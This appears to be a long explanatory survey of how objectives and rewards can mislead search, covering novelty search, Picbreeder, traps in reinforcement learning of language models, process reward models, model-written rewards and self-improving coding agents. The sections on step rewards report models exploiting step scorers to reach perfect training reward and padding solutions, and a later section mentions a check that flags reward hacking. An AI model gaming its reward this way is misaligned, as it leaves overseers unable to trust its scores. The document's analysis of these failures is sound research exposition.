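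Their check resembles what Altenberg calls evolvability, the chance that a child scores higher than its parents. Evolvability correctly predicted how well crossover and mutation would do on his counterexample, but measuring it took as much computation as running the genetic algorithm, because the algorithm had to supply the high-scoring parents. Evolvability can also mislead, because on a "long path" problem an improvement is always close by, but the path to the goal has so many steps that the search takes far too long.

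Smith and colleagues measure evolvability separately at each level of fitness, which shows where a search is likely to stall. On artificial landscapes, samples collected during simple hill climbing gave the same predictions as random samples. But scores on those landscapes were spread evenly around the average, unlike in the robot problem, where good candidates were rare.

The distribution of scores can give an early warning. *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (2025) examined programs for controlling the weak car in Mountain Car. Most programs scored badly, a few scored close to the best, and almost none fell in between. A designer who saw such a gap would know that there are few intermediate steps for the score to reward, but not whether the poor programs lie on a plateau or on a slope that leads the wrong way.

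## Does the case against objectives hold beyond its first experiments?

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman extend the lesson of the maze and walking-robot experiments to science, art, careers and companies. They claim that great achievements become less likely when people make them objectives, and that the best way to reach them may be to have no objective at all. They also argue that very ambitious goals are almost always deceptive. If they are right, a designer with such a goal doesn't need to test for deception.

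### The general argument

Stanley and Lehman start from the premise that stepping stones rarely resemble what they lead to. The first computers used vacuum tubes, but the people who developed vacuum tubes weren't thinking about computers. The microwave oven came from the magnetron, a radar component, after Percy Spencer noticed in 1946 that one had melted a chocolate bar in his pocket. An objective rewards whatever looks closest to the goal, so a funder who paid only for work that resembled computing would have passed over the vacuum tube.

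They add that an ambitious goal lies many stepping stones away, so nobody can list the stones in advance. They accept that aiming at a goal makes sense when it is only one stone away. For distant goals, they call the objective "the ultimate false compass" and advise people to collect novel and interesting things without knowing where they lead.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, had claimed more carefully that *most* ambitious objectives "do not illuminate a path to themselves". They also pose a dilemma. If a fixed goal is deceptive, the search stalls, and if it isn't, innovation stops once the search reaches the goal. But the second outcome is a success for someone who wanted to reach the goal, and a failure only for someone who wants innovation to go on forever.

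The historical examples are weak evidence because Stanley and Lehman chose them from successes. They don't show how many aimless projects led nowhere. The thesis is also hard to test because it exempts modest goals. The book describes problems without deception as trivial, since their stepping stones would be obvious. By that standard, any goal that people reach by aiming at it counts as modest. A fair test needs a measure of ambition that doesn't depend on whether people reach the goal.

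Walking is one possible test of the case against objectives, since Lehman and Stanley chose it for its difficulty. On open ground, Conti and colleagues' humanoid did better with plain reward than with novelty alone.

Lehman and Stanley's 2011 chapter partly answers the objection that the original mazes were hand-picked. They report that novelty search also outperformed objective-based search on a wide variety of randomly generated mazes, and that objectives became less useful as the problems got harder. This makes the maze result more general but doesn't extend it to other kinds of task.

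### Images that nobody was looking for

Their best-known evidence from outside robotics is Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Secretan, Beato and colleagues present it in *Picbreeder* as a way to search when quality is subjective or hard to express as a formula. Visitors pick the most appealing images from a small set, and the site shows mutated offspring of their choices. They can publish a result, and others can continue from it. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that after seven years the site had almost 10,000 images and more than 1,000 users.

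A small network draws each image. For each pixel, it takes the coordinates and the distance from the centre and returns a shade of grey. The nodes apply functions such as sines and Gaussians, which produce repetition and symmetry. NEAT, the algorithm from the maze experiments, mutates the networks and lets them grow.

Users found butterflies, cars and faces this way, often from ancestors that looked like something else. The most famous image, a skull, descends from pictures resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users who came wanting a particular kind of image often left frustrated.

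Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, used six of these images as objectives. They kept Picbreeder's software but replaced the human with a fitness function that compared each candidate with the target, pixel by pixel. They did 20 runs per target, each lasting up to 30,000 generations. A run succeeded if its best image came within a threshold they gave as an average error of 5.75%.

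| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs solved, of 20 | Average generations when solved | Connections in the original | Connections when re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – | 57 | – |

With 15 images per generation, the skull's lineage took about 1,100 images. Each run that tried to reproduce it evaluated 4.5 million and failed. The algorithm and the networks had already produced the skull once, so the failures can't be explained by an inability to produce it.

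But the 1,100 images cover only the lineage that led to the skull and omit what users bred in other lineages. Woolley and Stanley picked the skull after someone had found it. They acknowledge that even a human would find it virtually impossible to evolve the skull again from scratch, and reply that Picbreeder's real achievement is consistently producing interesting images, whichever they turn out to be. That describes Picbreeder fairly, but it changes what counts as success. In the hard maze, novelty search reached the goal that fitness-based search missed. On Picbreeder, searching without a target has not been shown to reach any image that someone specified beforehand.

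How ambitious the targets were doesn't fully explain the failures either. All 20 runs missed the Warp, which took five generations on Picbreeder and has only 12 connections. Yet 11 runs found the Crescent, which had taken 12 generations. Five generations is modest by most standards, so the way the fitness function compared images may explain part of the result.

Woolley and Stanley anticipate this objection. In a preliminary test, they supplied the correct wiring for the Simple image and let evolution adjust only the connection strengths. The same fitness function then succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, so it can guide a search when the structure is known. They also argue that a more accurate measure of resemblance would make the search harder, because the early ancestors of the Eye look nothing like an eye and would be penalised more severely.

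### Choosing without a target

Picbreeder's users had no common target, but they did select images, and they were good at noticing when a blob had potential. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how much depends on who chooses by rebuilding Picbreeder with a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, in place of the users.

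Their project page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), reports how varied the published images were in meaning, based on captions that a model wrote. The human archive scored 0.730 and random choices scored 0.692. When a model made the choices, the score was 0.696 with its default settings and 0.734 when the researchers divided the choices among 1,000 agents. With one of the longer memory settings, the score fell to 0.661, below random choice. In one run with that setting, the images the model rated highest were all tops of drink cans.

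Removing the target therefore doesn't guarantee a wide search, since a chooser with a narrow taste can settle on one theme. The gain from many agents fits Lehman and Stanley's view that culture advances through a multitude of conflicting individual aims. (The 1,000-agent archive also contains many fine patterns that are hard to interpret, so a wide spread doesn't mean that the images are as good as the human ones.)

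The project page also compares three networks that draw skulls. Kumar and colleagues trained one of them in 2025 by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce an error. An objective-based method can therefore produce the skull, which counts against the strongest reading of Woolley and Stanley's result.

However, changing a single weight in this network distorts the skull beyond recognition. In the network that Picbreeder's users bred, changing one weight can open the mouth or close an eye. The model-bred skull falls between the two. Woolley and Stanley had warned of a similar problem, because even their successful runs produced networks with far more parts than the originals. They attribute this to the search being rewarded for fixing one patch of the image at a time. Picbreeder may therefore be better evidence that objectives lead to badly organised solutions than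 that they put solutions out of reach. Bad organisation matters most to someone who wants to build on the result.

### Too many ways to be new

The thesis also depends on the alternative working, and novelty search can fail badly. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could drive into the space outside. Novelty search had solved the enclosed maze in 39 of 40 runs, but it solved the open one in only 5 of 100. Fitness-based search solved the open maze in 2 of 100. If the two methods were equally likely to succeed, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 44% of the time.

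In the enclosed maze, a robot soon has to learn to get past walls to end somewhere new. Outside the maze, it can end somewhere new by driving in a slightly different direction, so the search rewards robots that have learned nothing about the maze. The size of the space also matters, because the end points in the archive tend to spread evenly. If the area that robots can reach were ten times as wide and ten times as high as the maze, an even spread would put only one end point in a hundred inside the maze. The enclosed search needed about 35,000 evaluations, and a hundredfold increase would bring that to 3.5 million, far beyond the 250,000 that Lehman and Stanley allowed.

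They reply that fitness did no better, so novelty search's failure doesn't make the objective a good guide. That is true of this maze, where the distance score was deceptive from the beginning. But the result weakens the practical advice to give up the objective, because doing so gained almost nothing here.

Cuccu and Gomez (2011), in *When Novelty Is Not Enough*, found a similar limit. They point out that earlier studies had used problems with a limited number of different solutions. On a task with a much larger solution space, selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting for fitness. They then used novelty to keep the population varied while fitness still guided the search.

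Adding features to a description of behaviour greatly enlarges the space to search when those features can vary independently, like the irrelevant points in Kistemaker and Whiteson's test. If a search divides each feature into ten ranges, two independent features give 100 kinds of behaviour and ten give 10 billion. A long description can still give a small space if its features depend heavily on one another.

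Lehman and Stanley suggest a minimal criterion for tasks that lack natural limits. In the open maze, the designer could give a novelty score of zero to every robot that ends outside, which would replace the missing walls with a selection rule. But the designer has to know that the space outside is useless, which may be hard in an unfamiliar task.

### Surprise instead of novelty

Surprise search, like novelty search, is an alternative to following an objective. It measures how far a behaviour is from a prediction instead of from earlier behaviours, and it did about as well as novelty search or better in the enclosed mazes. In *Surprise Search* (2016), Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis liken novelty to position and surprise to velocity.

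If $p_1, \dots, p_n$ are the predicted behaviours nearest to candidate $i$, its surprise is

$$s(i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} d(i, p_j),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two behaviours. Designers choose how many past generations to use, how to extrapolate from them, and whether to make one prediction for the whole population or several for separate groups.

The two scores can rank behaviours in opposite orders. On the board with the U-shaped wall, suppose the population's average end point moved from B3 to C3 over the last two generations. A straight-line prediction puts the next one at D3. An agent that ends at D3 therefore has a surprise score of zero, even if no agent has been there before. An agent that goes back to A3 scores 3, even though earlier agents have already been there. Surprise search can therefore send a population back the way it came, which is useful in a dead end.

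Its success supports Lehman and Stanley's claim that a search can do well without an objective. It also suggests that novelty itself isn't essential, as long as something drives the search away from its established patterns of behaviour. But like Lehman and Stanley, Gravina and colleagues describe behaviour by the robot's end position, so their result depends on the same choice of what to measure.

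### Splitting the objective

The title of a paper by Boldi, Ding and Spector is a direct reply to *Abandoning Objectives*. Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, keep the objective but stop adding its parts into a single score. They divide a task into regions or stretches of time, and count the reward from each part as a separate objective. They then choose parents by lexicase selection:

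1. Put the objectives in random order.
2. Keep only the candidates with the best score on the first objective.
3. Among these, keep only the best on the next objective, and continue down the list until one candidate remains or the objectives run out.
4. Use a remaining candidate as a parent, and reshuffle the objectives before choosing the next one.

A candidate that is best at one thing can therefore reproduce even if its total score is poor. The procedure does not measure how different two candidates are.

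The board shows what this can and can't protect. At each step, an agent earns a reward equal to the reduction in its straight-line distance to the goal, and rewards earned in row 3 are counted separately from those earned in rows 1 and 2. The agents below all start at A3. One enters the pocket, and the others turn upward at B3 and follow the top of the wall.

| Final cell | Row 3 | Rows 1 and 2 | Total |
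|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| B1 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| C1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| D1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| E1 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

Selection by total score favours the agent in the pocket until another agent reaches E1. When the reward is split, an agent at C1 already beats the one in the pocket whenever rows 1 and 2 come first in the order. An agent at B1 still loses on both objectives, because it has lost reward by leaving row 3 and hasn't yet regained any. Splitting the reward makes the trap smaller but doesn't protect every stepping stone on this board.

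Boldi and colleagues tested the method on the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit all 64 squares without landing on any twice. The score is the number of squares visited before the first mistake. This score is deceptive because a tour that misses one square may look nothing like a complete tour. They split the board into 4, 16 or 64 regions and treated the number of squares visited in each as a separate objective. Performance rose with the number of objectives, and with 16 or 64 the method found longer tours than MAP-Elites. On a version of Lehman and Stanley's maze, it found the best solution faster than MAP-Elites.

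The experiments included only ten runs of each method. When the task was to reach as many different places as possible with little energy, MAP-Elites generally explored more widely, as one would expect if the split objectives preserve variety only where it earns reward. Even so, the experiments show that a search can solve deceptive tasks using only reward for progress, as long as it doesn't reduce that reward to one number.

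### Does the description bring the objective back?

In a search, the objective can serve as the test for success, as a score for partial progress, or as the designer's reason for measuring one feature of behaviour rather than another. Novelty search removes only the score for partial progress.

Lehman and Stanley acknowledge this. They advise ignoring features that have nothing to do with the objective, which nobody can do without an objective in mind. As an alternative, they mention a universal measure of difference between behaviours, based on information theory, that Gomez proposed in 2009. It would spare the designer from choosing which features to compare, but the search might then explore differences that don't matter.

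Kistemaker and Whiteson's ideal description of behaviour would group candidates by what their descendants are likely to achieve. They note that calculating this is impractical for any realistic task, and that anyone who could do it would already know every candidate's fitness and have no need to search. Such a description would already contain the solution, as an exact table of distances to the goal would.

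Rougher descriptions, such as a robot's end position, contain much less. Boldi and colleagues also rely on position when they split a maze into regions. Their method and novelty search may therefore both succeed because they can tell apart robots that are equally far from the goal but in different places.

### Does one failed objective condemn the rest?

Woolley and Stanley argue that there is no reason to expect that a measure of distance to the goal will reward the right stepping stones, and that trying to describe the objective more precisely is misguided. Their experiment supports this for measures of resemblance to the goal. But the number of steps remaining also measures distance to the goal, and it rewards every stepping stone on the shortest route. On the board, replacing straight-line distance with the number of moves remaining removed the trap without changing the goal.

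The thesis is therefore most convincing as a claim about what people know, because whether anyone has information about the route to a goal matters more than how far away the goal is. An inventor who wanted a computer before anyone had built a vacuum tube could not have counted the remaining steps. A robotics team with recordings of people doing a task can estimate how many steps its robot needs, even if the task is difficult.

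Stanley and Lehman's answer is to stop setting a goal in advance. They write that greatness is possible for people who stop demanding what it should be, and Woolley and Stanley propose judging evolutionary algorithms by the range of their discoveries instead of by how reliably they reach a target. An artist or a basic research programme may be able to work without a fixed goal, but a designer whose robot has to leave a building by a particular exit can't.

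## Do traps persist when language models are trained or used for search?

Most learners in the earlier experiments started out knowing nothing about their task. A language model has learned from a vast amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, so it can often do much of the task already. It also has billions of parameters, and with so many possible changes, it seems less likely that every one would make things worse. The traps seen in small problems might therefore disappear.

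More parameters help a learner escape traps only if it can use the extra directions, so a model's size alone doesn't settle whether it will get stuck. On the rippled landscape with 128 parameters, the genetic algorithm did worse as more parameters affected the score, while evolution strategies still worked.

### What a head start changes

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models fit the usual reinforcement learning scheme. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and the reward is typically zero until the answer is complete. A program can then compare a maths answer with the known one, or run tests on code. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This sparse reward gives no partial credit that could mislead the model.

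Such a reward works only if the model sometimes succeeds. On the ten-press combination lock, an agent that already got each press right 90% of the time would succeed in 35% of episodes, while an agent pressing at random would succeed in one in 1,024. On a lock with 100 presses, the first agent would succeed in only about one in 38,000 episodes.

*RLVR Landscapes for Iterated Multiplications Can Be Benign* (Rubin and Ringel, 2026) describes a debate over whether this training teaches a model new reasoning or mainly makes it use its existing reasoning more often. If it does the latter, successful training shows only that there are few traps near the starting point. Practitioners also routinely describe runs as trapped in a local optimum, and Rubin and Ringel wanted to know whether the reward itself creates such traps.

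### Counting traps in a small task

The model reads a row of symbols and must multiply them together, using a table that gives the product of any two. After reading each symbol, it writes one of its own, and it earns a reward of 1 if the last symbol it writes is the product of the whole row. The earlier symbols it writes earn no reward. With two symbols, 0 and 1, the task is parity, which means telling whether the row has an odd number of ones. A good policy writes the parity so far, so for 1, 0, 1, 1 it writes 1, 1, 0, 1.

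The simplest policies Rubin and Ringel study are lookup tables, with an entry for each combination of position, current input and previous output. They prove that if the inputs are independent and uniformly random, these policies have no traps, because changing one entry at a time can turn any table into a perfect one without ever lowering the reward.

The proof relies on unused symbols. Suppose the policy writes the same symbol for two different running products, which loses information it needs later. There are as many symbols as products, so at least one symbol is unused at that position. The policy never uses the entries that would follow this symbol, so changing them to suit one of the two products doesn't affect the reward. The policy can then switch that product to the unused symbol without losing reward.

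A learner that follows the gradient can't prepare the switch, because entries that the policy never uses have a gradient of zero. Rubin and Ringel compared such a learner with a random search that changes one entry at a time and accepts any change that doesn't lower the reward. They computed all rewards exactly, so there was no sampling noise. They also tested replacing 2% of the learner's entries with random ones at regular intervals.

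| Task | Random search: runs solved | Reinforcement learning | With random resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, 10 inputs | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Five symbols, regular table, 8 inputs | 60 of 60 | 17 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
| Five symbols, irregular table, 8 inputs | 60 of 60 | 23 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Irregular table, 7 inputs, policy sees three inputs ahead | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

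The random search and reinforcement learning used the same reward function. The random search always reached the highest reward, but reinforcement learning often stalled because it could not move between equally good tables. A training run that levels off therefore does not prove that the reward contains a trap.

Real traps appear when neighbouring inputs tend to be alike. Let $k$ be the probability that an input repeats the one before it. For parity, the bits are independent at $k = 0.5$, and most repeat the one before at $k = 0.9$. With up to eight bits there are at most about 1.1 billion tables, few enough for Rubin and Ringel to examine every one. More than 99.99% of the local maxima could be escaped through a series of changes that left the reward unchanged until one raised it.

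The remaining maxima were all shortcuts that ignore one or two inputs. A shortcut that ignores $m$ inputs scores

$$\frac{1 + (2k - 1)^m}{2},$$

which at $k = 0.9$ gives 0.90 for one input and 0.82 for two. A policy would get the same scores by assuming that each ignored bit repeats its neighbour. With one such bit, the assumption holds 90% of the time. With two, the parity also comes out right when both assumptions are wrong, so the score is $0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$. The first changes towards the correct rule spoil the shortcut before the rest of the rule is in place, and they cost up to 4 percentage points of reward.

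The 99.99% figure is a share of local maxima, not of searches. Traps made up fewer than one in 10,000 of the maxima, but about one in eight random searches still ended in one. Training problems for language models probably contain many regularities that a shortcut could exploit, so the version with correlated inputs may be more realistic.

Traps were also common when the policy had to use the same entries at every position. None of the 12 random searches solved this version with seven inputs, and their average reward was 0.897. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also reuse their weights at every position, but they receive information about position too. Rubin and Ringel found that a small transformer could learn separate rules for each position. When they moved it through a series of tables on an escape route, its reward did not drop on 159 of 180 steps and fell by at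 most 0.2 percentage points on the others.

Learning from reward alone was much harder for the transformer. Without a strong bonus for keeping its choices random, every run stayed at chance on rows of eight symbols. With a bonus 10 to 100 times the usual size, accuracy exceeded 95% in five of eight runs with the regular table and three of eight with the irregular one.

This transformer had about 800,000 parameters and no pretraining. Rubin and Ringel warn that a bonus this strong would probably damage a pretrained model, and that their tables are only a rough caricature of a transformer. Their results can't show how many traps a large model encounters in practice.

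### A network that fits only the path it takes

A learner can also trap itself through what its network stores. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two branches, S and E, and then has to reproduce two numbers it observes. Three numbers can occur, but the network has only two dimensions to represent them, so it can't keep all three fully separate.

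On branch S, the agent needs either numbers 1 and 3 together or numbers 2 and 3. On branch E, it needs either 1 and 3 or 1 and 2. Branch S gives a reward of 0 and branch E gives 0.5, in each case minus the squared error of the agent's answers. The table shows the return from each branch once the network has adapted perfectly to one of them.

| Network adapted to | Numbers it stores in one direction | Return from S | Return from E |
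|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 and 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| E | 2 and 3 | −1 | 0.5 |

An agent that always takes branch S never needs numbers 1 and 2 at the same time, so nothing trains its network to keep them apart. If it then tries branch E, it mixes them up and earns less than it would on S. The agent measures both returns correctly, but E would become the better branch if the agent kept taking it and its network adapted.

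Shi and colleagues prove that both habits are stable when the network always adapts perfectly to the current mix of branches. With these rewards, the threshold is choosing E about 44% of the time, and an agent that starts below it ends up always choosing S.

Occasional exploration doesn't help. According to the paper's analysis, the agent stays in its habit even if it is forced to choose E up to 38% of the time, because the network still gains more by serving S. On the combination lock, entering the code correctly once was enough to reveal the large reward, but here the agent has to visit E often enough to change what its network stores.

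When agents were trained with PPO in a network restricted to two dimensions, only 4 of the 100 runs that started with a low preference for E ended up favouring it, compared with all 100 that started with a high preference. With 64 dimensions, every run ended up favouring E, whatever its starting preference.

In this task, extra capacity removed the trap, consistent with the argument for large models. But Shi and colleagues prove that some tasks of this type have a trap whenever a network has at least two dimensions but fewer dimensions than features to store. The risk of a trap therefore depends on the network's size relative to the task. They did not test language models, whose tasks may involve far more features than the network has dimensions.

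In a longer task with four stages, some agents were temporarily started at later stages, much as Go-Explore restarts from stored situations. This raised the final return in all 20 paired comparisons. It also raised the final return in 20 further pairs where the part of the network that forms the representation was frozen, so practice at the later stages helped even without a better representation.

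### Rewarding each step of a solution

A reward for the final answer alone doesn't tell a model which of its steps was wrong. Process reward models fill this gap by scoring each step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common form of the reward for step $z_t$ in a solution to problem $x$,

$$r_t = \log q(z_t \text{ is correct} \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_t),$$

where $q$ is the probability that the process reward model assigns. It cites work in which such supervision was highly effective for mathematical reasoning, but warns that dense rewards aren't automatically better. If the scorer rewards steps that merely sound plausible, the model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

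How the designer combines the step scores can also create a bias. If each score is the logarithm of a probability, it is never positive, so when the scores are added up, an extra step can never raise the total. Averaging the scores instead can reward padding. If a solution has one good step that scores 1 and one bad step that scores 0, adding eight trivial but correct steps, each scoring 1, raises the average from 0.5 to 0.9.

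*ScalePRM* (2025) reports that training drifted towards longer or shorter solutions, depending on the reward scheme. When the average step score made up 40% of the reward and the verdict on the whole solution 60%, the reward and the number of steps both rose steadily. Under that formula, the eight trivial steps would add 0.16 points to the reward without changing the answer. A different scheme led models to write their solutions as a single step. In runs without rules on answer format, models trained with step scorers exploited them to reach a perfect training reward within 50 to 100 updates.

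*Stop Summation* (2025) found a cause of such shrinkage. One version of the training compared each step's reward with the average step reward of other answers to the same problem. This penalised answers with more steps even when their total reward was the same. The model eventually wrote each answer as a single step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps.

These drifts look like misspecification rather than deception, because the models were moving towards what the training rewarded. In another run, *Stop Summation* doubled the weight of the step rewards for the language model Qwen2.5-7B. Training collapsed at update 365, even though the model also received rewards for correct answers. Reward and accuracy both fell sharply, so the collapse was neither a successful exploit nor the plateau that a trap produces.

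A step reward would be deceptive if the correct solution had the highest total reward but began with steps that received low scores. The model would then learn to abandon that approach before reaching the answer. To show this, an experiment would have to find a solution with a higher total reward that the model failed to reach. A change in the length of solutions would not be enough evidence.

### Paying for resemblance to an instruction

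Models that process both images and text can reward an agent for following written instructions. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied rewards that measure how closely an agent's recent behaviour resembles an instruction. The model turns each into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the reward is higher when the two vectors point in similar directions.

This measure rewards near misses. If the instruction is to pick up a tool and then fix a machine, it may reward an agent that only picks up the tool. Order also has little effect on the score, so an agent that maintains a machine before switching it off can score almost as well as one that switches it off first. In Montezuma's Revenge, the measure rewarded agents for falling off cliffs.

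Huang and colleagues compared these rewards with DEIR, an exploration bonus for new observations. They also tested a repair called BiMI, which rewards each instruction only once, and only when the resemblance exceeds a strict threshold. BiMI then reduces the reward for instructions that the model constantly marks as fulfilled. In the table, higher scores are better, and the resemblance reward is Pixl2R, one of the two they tested.

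| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Resemblance | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Resemblance with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Resemblance with BiMI and exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In all three games, the agent did worse with the resemblance reward than with no extra reward. The repair helped considerably in Minigrid, but in Crafter, the repair and the bonus together scored far below the bonus alone. The full combination clearly beat the bonus alone only in Montezuma's Revenge.

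Huang and colleagues came closer to isolating deception in another test. They took a reward that correctly detected every subgoal and damaged it in two ways. One version left out some of the rewards for real subgoals. The other kept them all but added one-off rewards of 0.1 at other places on the map, and this harmed learning more. Because every subgoal was still rewarded and each added reward could be collected only once, the added rewards resemble the misleading breadcrumbs in Dann and colleagues' grid world. The finding also supports later robot reward models that give no reward when they can't recognise the situation.

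### Reward functions written by a language model

A language model can also write the reward as a program, which a designer can read and correct. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write extra rewards for agents trained with PPO. In the iterative version, the language model received the results of short trial runs and could revise its reward up to three times. The table gives average success rates over ten runs on four grid-world tasks.

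| Task | No extra reward | First attempt | After revision | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8: fetch a key, open a door, reach a goal | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor: find a key and pass a locked door | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap: cross a room with lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms: find a goal in one of four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

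On DoorKey, Wang and colleagues attribute about 96% of the variation in results to which reward the language model wrote and very little to luck in training, although the uncertainty range reaches down to 66%. The learner and the task stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the reward can cause poor results.

One reward for DoorKey gave the agent 0.02 for every forward move. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Wang and colleagues used, collecting 0.02 at every step forever is worth 2 points. If reaching the goal earns 1 point and the time limit is long, never finishing can be the best policy, so the reward is probably misspecified. The losses on LavaGap and FourRooms could come from deceptive rewards, but the success rates alone aren't enough to identify the cause.

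It is also unclear how much the revisions themselves helped. The revising model received warnings about common mistakes that the first-attempt model did not. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on two tasks with Haiku, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, giving the first-attempt and revising models the same warnings and task description. None of the six differences remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

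One of the system's automatic checks flagged possible reward hacking when an agent earned a high reward but rarely succeeded. Removing this check raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100% in a small test with three runs per setting, apparently because false alarms had led the language model to change rewards that were working. Another check was meant to detect agents stuck in a local optimum, but it needed more than 1,000 trial episodes. Trials on these tasks normally lasted 500, so it was never triggered.

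### Choosing which agent to build on

Language models can also mutate the candidates in an evolutionary search. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), the candidates are coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and edit software. An agent edits its own code to produce a new version, which the search then tests. The name comes from the Gödel Machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only when it can prove the change useful.

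The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of working agents and picks parents from it, as quality-diversity algorithms do. An agent with a modest score can therefore still lead to a better one. A search that always edited its highest-scoring agent would be a hill climber, with the benchmark score as its reward. The agents can't change the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

As *Hyperagents* (2026) points out, this design assumes that an agent that codes better should also be better at improving itself, because editing an agent is a coding task. That is plausible when the benchmark tests coding, but an agent that became better at writing poems would have no such advantage when it edited its own code.

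The Huxley-Gödel Machine, also from 2025, questions the assumption even for coding agents. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine's finding as a mismatch between an agent's benchmark performance and its potential for self-improvement. The agent that scores highest now is therefore not always the best one to build on, so benchmark scores can mislead a search in the same way as a deceptive reward.

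The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by the test results of its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 60% of its tests, but its clade has passed only 30 of 100. Agent B passes 45%, and its clade has passed 55 of 100. Selection by clade favours B, even though A has the higher score.

Much like Osband and colleagues' randomised value functions, the search draws a plausible success rate for each clade and expands the clade with the highest draw. It therefore sometimes expands a clade that started poorly but has had few tests.

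This measure resembles Kistemaker and Whiteson's descendant fitness probability, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from descendants it has already built and tested. Its theory shows that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value for every clade would be enough to reproduce the Gödel Machine's choices. But the true value depends on agents that don't exist yet, so the search has to rely on estimates.

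According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), a later system called the Red Queen Gödel Machine adds a reviewer agent, which judges the work on each coding task before the full test and evolves along with the coding agents. Its judgments make feedback denser, but a reviewer that approves near misses could mislead the search, as the resemblance rewards misled Huang and colleagues' agents.

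Clade records can be deceptive too. If an agent's first few descendants fail but a later one would have made a breakthrough, its clade looks poor even though it is worth exploring further. Random draws can still select that clade, but less often as failures accumulate.
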